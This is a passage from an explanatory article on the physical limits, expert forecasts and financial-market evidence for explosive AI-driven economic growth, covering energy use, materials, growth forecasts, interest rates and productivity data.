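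Solar power would avoid most of this extra heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. But only about half of the sunlight that strikes the Earth reaches the surface. If panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, a tenfold increase in energy use would require panels on about 1 percent of the Earth's surface, an area somewhat larger than half the Sahara. A thousandfold increase would require covering the whole planet, including the oceans.

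Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that thermodynamics will become the ultimate bottleneck in the coming decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. That is plausible on these assumptions, but a decade of growth at 30 percent a year would already count as explosive. It would make the economy 14 times as large as today's and end well before the planet overheated. Physical limits rule out a singularity, which would need infinite output, but not growth on this scale.

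### Growing output faster than energy use

Energy use can grow more slowly than output if people waste less energy and buy more things that need little of it, such as software or medical advice. Economists call this *decoupling*, and some is already happening. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that electricity use rose by 3 percent in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand. Total energy demand therefore rose by about 1.3 percent, while world output typically grows by about 3 percent a year.

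In the United States, electricity use grew by less than 0.7 percent a year in the decade before 2025, judging by figures in IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, while the economy grew by more than 2 percent a year. In 2025 electricity use grew by 2 percent, and data centres accounted for about half of the increase. The earlier figures also somewhat exaggerate how far economic growth outpaced energy use, because Americans import many goods made using energy in other countries.

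If energy use keeps growing about half as fast as output, a thousandfold increase in output requires only about 32 times as much energy. The waste heat would be a little over 1 watt per square metre, and solar panels would have to cover about 4 percent of the Earth's surface. Building that much capacity in 26 years would still be an enormous project, but it would be within the planet's physical limits.

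Whether decoupling would continue during an explosion depends on what causes the growth. The IEA estimates that faster growth from AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1 to 4 percent, because the extra growth would be mostly in knowledge-intensive services in rich countries. But that estimate is for AI that makes people more productive at their tasks. The economy Altman imagines, in which robots build robots, would need mines, factories and transport, and its energy use might grow almost as fast as its output.

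Decoupling also has limits. *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?* (Furse, 2025) reviews research that links the economy to the second law of thermodynamics through *exergy*, the part of energy that can do useful work. An electric motor that already turns 95 percent of its electricity into motion cannot become much more efficient. Everyone also needs some food, heating and transport, however much of their income they spend on software.

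### How much power AI uses now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5 percent of the world's total, or 55 gigawatts on average. The IEA expects this to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030. It expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to roughly triple over the same period, which is about 25 percent growth a year. If chips also keep becoming 30 to 40 percent more efficient each year, AI computing power would grow by roughly 60 to 75 percent a year, not counting any improvement in software.

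Energy is a much smaller obstacle to automating research than to automating all work. Sharma assumes that AI hardware in practice performs about 10^12 operations per joule and that a brain performs about 10^16 operations per second, though estimates for the brain range from 10^15 to 10^17. An AI worker matching the brain would then need 10 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. Ten million artificial researchers, about as many as there are human ones, would need 100 gigawatts, or half a percent of the world's current energy use. A billion AI workers would need half of the world's current energy use, or about a quarter of a percent if chips became 200 times as efficient.

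For the next few years, the main difficulty is building everything fast enough. The IEA reports these typical delays:

| What a data centre needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| A new chip factory | about 2 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| A grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

An advanced AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. The IEA expects the world to invest $3.9 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030. A shortage of high-end memory chips limits new AI servers to about 25 gigawatts a year and could last until at least late 2027.

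These delays matter more the faster the economy grows. While a company waited ten years for a grid connection, an economy growing at 30 percent a year would become 14 times as large. Explosive growth would therefore require building power stations and grids much faster, as well as data centres. Some of the delays come from planning rules and queues, which governments can change. Companies can also build their own gas-fired power stations, but they have to wait for the turbines. The IEA also estimates that a reliable supply requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre needs.

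### Whether materials would run short

Herrmann-Pillath gives smartphones as an example of faster growth. If companies released better phones ever more often, people would throw away the old ones sooner, and the economy would use more materials. Growth that consists of building more robots and data centres would also use more materials. Not every kind of growth would, since a better medicine may need no more material than the one it replaces.

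Suppose use of a metal has always grown by 3 percent a year and then starts growing by 30 percent a year. Within nine years, people would extract as much of it as in all of previous history. Recycling could supply some of the metal, but not most of it, because old products contain much less metal than a rapidly growing economy needs.

Economists usually reply that shortages raise prices, which encourages people to find new deposits and use substitutes. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of any raw materials Ehrlich chose would fall. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990 the world's population had grown by more than 800 million, but all five metals had become cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

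But the result depended on the dates. Litowitz and colleagues cite the investor Jeremy Grantham, who found that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011. Prices also leave out most of the damage mining does to land, water and wildlife. The bet shows that people can adapt to growing demand over a decade, but nobody has tested whether they could adapt to growth ten times as fast.

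In the short run, a single supply disruption can matter more than how much of a material is in the ground. Chip factories need helium for cooling, and nothing else works as well. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 war in the Middle East damaged its plants, and chip makers had to draw on their stockpiles.

### Whether people need explosive growth

Herrmann-Pillath finally asks, "Do we really need explosive growth?" He argues that productivity is worth only as much as the needs it serves, and that many internet businesses already create the needs they satisfy. If AI did this throughout the economy, people would be letting it decide what they want.

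O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) share his doubts about growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that developing advanced AI in an economy that depends on growth increases social, environmental and existential risks, and that policies from post-growth research could reduce these risks.

One reply is that billions of people are still poor and want clean water and better housing without any persuasion. At 30 percent growth, average incomes could quadruple in a little over five years if the population stayed the same, compared with 47 years at 3 percent. But this argument supports a few years of very fast growth in poor countries, not decades of it everywhere. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, points out that people often treat future growth as a reason not to redistribute wealth now. Explosive growth might also do little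 for the poor if most of the income went to the owners of machines.

Another reply is that a need can be real even if people discover it only after someone invents a way to meet it. Nobody asked for MRI scanners in 1900, but patients already had tumours that doctors could not see. It is harder to say that an app designed to keep people scrolling meets a need they already had. Growth statistics count both, so we cannot tell from them which needs AI is serving.

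People who decide they have enough can usually work less, as Mill hoped they would, and output then grows more slowly. If AI did most of the work, people working less would no longer slow growth, because the machines could keep producing while their owners rested. Growth would slow only if people also bought less, or if investors or governments chose to build fewer machines.

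## What forecasts, markets and growth figures show

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Forecasters disagree partly about how capable AI will become and partly about which economic model to use.

### Where the forecasts differ

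Acemoglu's low forecast, from 2024, is that AI would raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of work that AI takes over by the saving on that work. He assumed that AI could profitably do about 5 percent of tasks, so his result implies an average saving of about 14 percent on those tasks.

The Economist points out that the 5 percent figure rests partly on research from 2023, when AI could do much less. Acemoglu also had a more lasting reason for caution. He thinks AI learns quickly when success is easy to measure, as in transcribing a recording, but can only imitate average people at tasks that depend on context, such as hiring the right candidate. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not refute this, because a computer can check a proof, which makes success easy to measure.

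Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu with a much higher estimate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that they expect AI to add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how many tasks companies can profitably automate and how fast they adopt AI. Aghion and Bunel think the boost would probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

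*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates this kind of calculation with new experiments and estimates a productivity gain of 20 percent over a decade. Workers with AI were 1.81 times as productive as those without it, and each year of AI progress cut the time per task by another 8 percent. By the middle of the decade, workers with AI would be 2.75 times as productive. The 20 percent seems to come from multiplying that 175 percent improvement by labour's share of costs (0.57) and the share of tasks (a fifth). But Acemoglu's method should use the time saved, which is 64 percent for someone who works 2.75 times as fast. That gives a gain of about 7 percent, still ten times his own result.

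The OECD estimates how much AI could raise productivity by combining the gains on each task with the share of tasks that AI affects in each industry and a forecast of adoption. Conversable Economist summarises its 2026 scenarios, in which AI adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if companies adopt it slowly, and up to 1.3 points if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did and becomes more capable. Even the middle of that range would be a big change for the G7 countries, where labour productivity grew by 0.6 percent a year between 2014 and 2023.

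Acemoglu's method could not produce explosive growth even with much more capable AI. If AI saved the same 14 percent on every task, productivity would rise by 14 percent over the decade, or about 1.3 percent a year. Forecasts of much faster growth depend on a feedback loop through investment or research.

| Forecast | Effect on annual growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | adds 0.07 points | AI does about 5% of tasks |
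| OECD, slow adoption | adds 0.2 to 0.4 points | companies are slow to use AI |
| Aghion and Bunel | adds 0.5 to 1.3 points | AI does more tasks than Acemoglu assumed |
| OECD, fast adoption | adds up to 1.3 points | AI spreads like mobile phones and improves |
| Korinek, fastest scenario | growth of 18% | AI can do nearly all human work |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | growth above 20% | AI does about a third of tasks and people reinvest heavily |
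| Leopold Aschenbrenner | growth of 30% or more by 2030 | AI improves itself in an intelligence explosion |

The last figure comes from a former OpenAI researcher, whose forecast O'Neill and colleagues include among their growth scenarios.

A convincing feedback loop does not guarantee faster growth. Harford imagines an economist in the late 1960s who noticed that the population was growing at a record rate, more people were going to university and computers were helping to design better computers. That economist might reasonably have predicted that growth in rich countries would double, but growth in the United States fell after 1970.

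### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed recent survey, by Karger and colleagues, ran between October 2025 and February 2026. It included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

Participants predicted average US growth for the five years ending in 2030 and the five years ending in 2050. They then repeated the forecasts for a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The table shows the median forecasts.

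| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

None of these medians is close to explosive growth. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, and even in that scenario they expected slower growth than the United States had between 1951 and 1973. They were quite uncertain, though, and their combined forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario leave a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent.

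Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The forecasts are also dated. The economists gave a 39 percent chance to a "slow" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In November 2026, METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, which makes the slow scenario look much less likely, although METR's tasks are easier to check than most freelance work.

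However, better AI might not change the growth forecasts much. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technologies take decades to spread. This is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050, twenty years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks.

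The wording of the questions also affects the answers. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes a survey of European economists in which 64 percent said AI would raise world growth "to 4-6%" over the next decade. The others said growth would stay the same. Many of the 64 percent added that they expected a smaller increase, so the figure overstates how many expected growth of 4 percent or more.

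### Why expected explosive growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices may reflect whether investors expect an economic explosion, because investors would lose money by ignoring one. Chow and colleagues argue that expecting an explosion would push up real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save now, while companies want to borrow more to build data centres and factories, so lenders can charge more.

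Economists summarise the effect on saving with an equation called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + η·g,

where g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ is the return people need to make waiting worthwhile, and η measures how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. If ρ is 1 percent and η is 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent.

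The link also appears in historical data. Chow and colleagues find that higher real interest rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada have tended to precede higher growth. The evidence is limited because these bonds are fairly new and because none of these countries has ever grown at close to 30 percent a year.

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says that the 30-year US real interest rate was 2.75 percent in March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but not unusual by historical standards. He concludes that investors are not confidently expecting even 10 percent growth any time soon, though he could not rule out 5 percent based on interest rates. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues said that low rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that investors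 were badly wrong.

A third possibility is that investors think an explosion may well happen but is far from certain. Suppose a 30-year bond would yield 2 percent a year if growth stayed normal. If growth exploded, people would be so rich that the bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to them. A 10 percent chance of an explosion would therefore lower the bond's price by about 10 percent and raise its yield only to 2.4 percent. A 50 percent chance would raise the yield to 4.4 percent, and a 90 percent chance to about 10 percent. The actual rate of 2.75 percent would fit a 20 percent chance. Nobody knows the normal rate accurately enough to measure the probability this way, but the calculation shows that modest interest rates rule out only a strong expectation of explosive growth.

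High interest rates would not prove that investors expected faster growth either, because people who thought AI might kill everyone would also have less reason to save.

### How bonds react to new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) finds that yields on US government bonds fell around the release dates of new AI models. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. The fall was more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors saw better models as a sign of faster growth, yields should have risen.

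Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and changed little around the other 13. The result for all 30 releases is statistically significant when Andrews and Farboodi look at 15 trading days on either side of each release, but not when they look at 30 days and adjust for the number of bonds they tested. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia showed no clear pattern, which is surprising if investors learned a great deal about AI from the releases.

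In a simple model, the fall in yields would mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. It could also mean that investors thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, had become less likely. Neither is an obvious response to good news about AI, and economists have suggested other explanations:

- **Bondholders may not share in the growth.** Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain how this could happen. If the gains go to people who own risky assets, the people who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer and want to save more.
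- **Government debt may become safer.** *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* describes the fall in yields as a puzzle and questions whether it really shows pessimism about growth. Faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors might accept a lower return for lending to it.
- **It may matter who controls the AI.** *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Björkegren, finds that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone could download.

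Chow and colleagues acknowledge that interest rates might not rise if growth brought valuable new products, because people would still want money to buy them. Someone who expects a cure for ageing in 2045, for example, has a good reason to save. But Maresca (2025) argues in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that households competing for wealth before AI arrives could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough.

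Low interest rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors don't confidently expect broadly shared explosive growth, but weaker evidence about whether they expect explosive growth that mostly enriches the owners of AI.

### Building AI and using it

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. This means the economy grew about 1.1 percent from the previous quarter, and would grow 4.3 percent if it kept up that pace for a year. The government raised its estimate because of strong consumer spending and business investment, which the AI boom was driving.

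A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not its computers turn out to be useful. In an economy of $32 trillion, an extra $320 billion of spending on American-made buildings and equipment adds 1 percentage point to that year's growth. Imported chips do not count, because another country produced them. Spending adds to growth again the following year only if it rises further.

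Gains from using AI should appear as more output per hour of work, but so far there is no sign of a productivity explosion. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

But we can't tell from one year's figure whether Acemoglu or the OECD is right. Productivity growth can easily change by half a percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Even the computer boom of the late 1990s added only about 0.65 points a year to total factor productivity, according to research that Karger and colleagues cite.

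Larger gains may come later. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports the OECD's finding that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI every day, and that most companies using it have not reorganised their work around it. The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively.

### Observations that would tell the forecasts apart

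Aschenbrenner's forecast is the easiest to test. World growth is about 3.2 percent in 2026. If the growth rate rose by the same factor each year to reach 30 percent by 2030, it would be about 5.6 percent in 2027 and nearly 10 percent in 2028. The OECD expects 3.3 percent in both years. If the OECD is right, growth could still explode later, but an explosion by 2030 would have to be extremely sudden.

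Telling the lower forecasts apart will take longer. Over five years, AI would raise productivity by only about 0.4 percent under Acemoglu's estimate and by almost 7 percent under the OECD's most optimistic scenario. Total factor productivity is a better test than GDP because it does not count the extra machines as a gain.

Wages could show which tasks AI is taking over. AI Frontiers suggests that if copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses, teachers and electricians hold up, Acemoglu is probably right that AI will automate only the easier tasks. If hospitals adopt AI as quickly as software companies do, the argument that regulation and other institutions will hold it back becomes much weaker.

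The most important test for explosive growth is whether research results increase with the computing power AI researchers use, even if the number of human researchers stays the same. AI Frontiers proposes tracking patents per dollar of research, the success rate of clinical trials and the time from starting research to filing a patent. In May 2026 it reported no upturn in scientific productivity. A rise in patents alone would not be convincing evidence, since the rise in patents per dollar that Fort and colleagues found did not speed up economic growth. A sustained rise in successful drug trials would be better evidence, because it would show that AI was helping with slow experimental work as well as producing more ideas.
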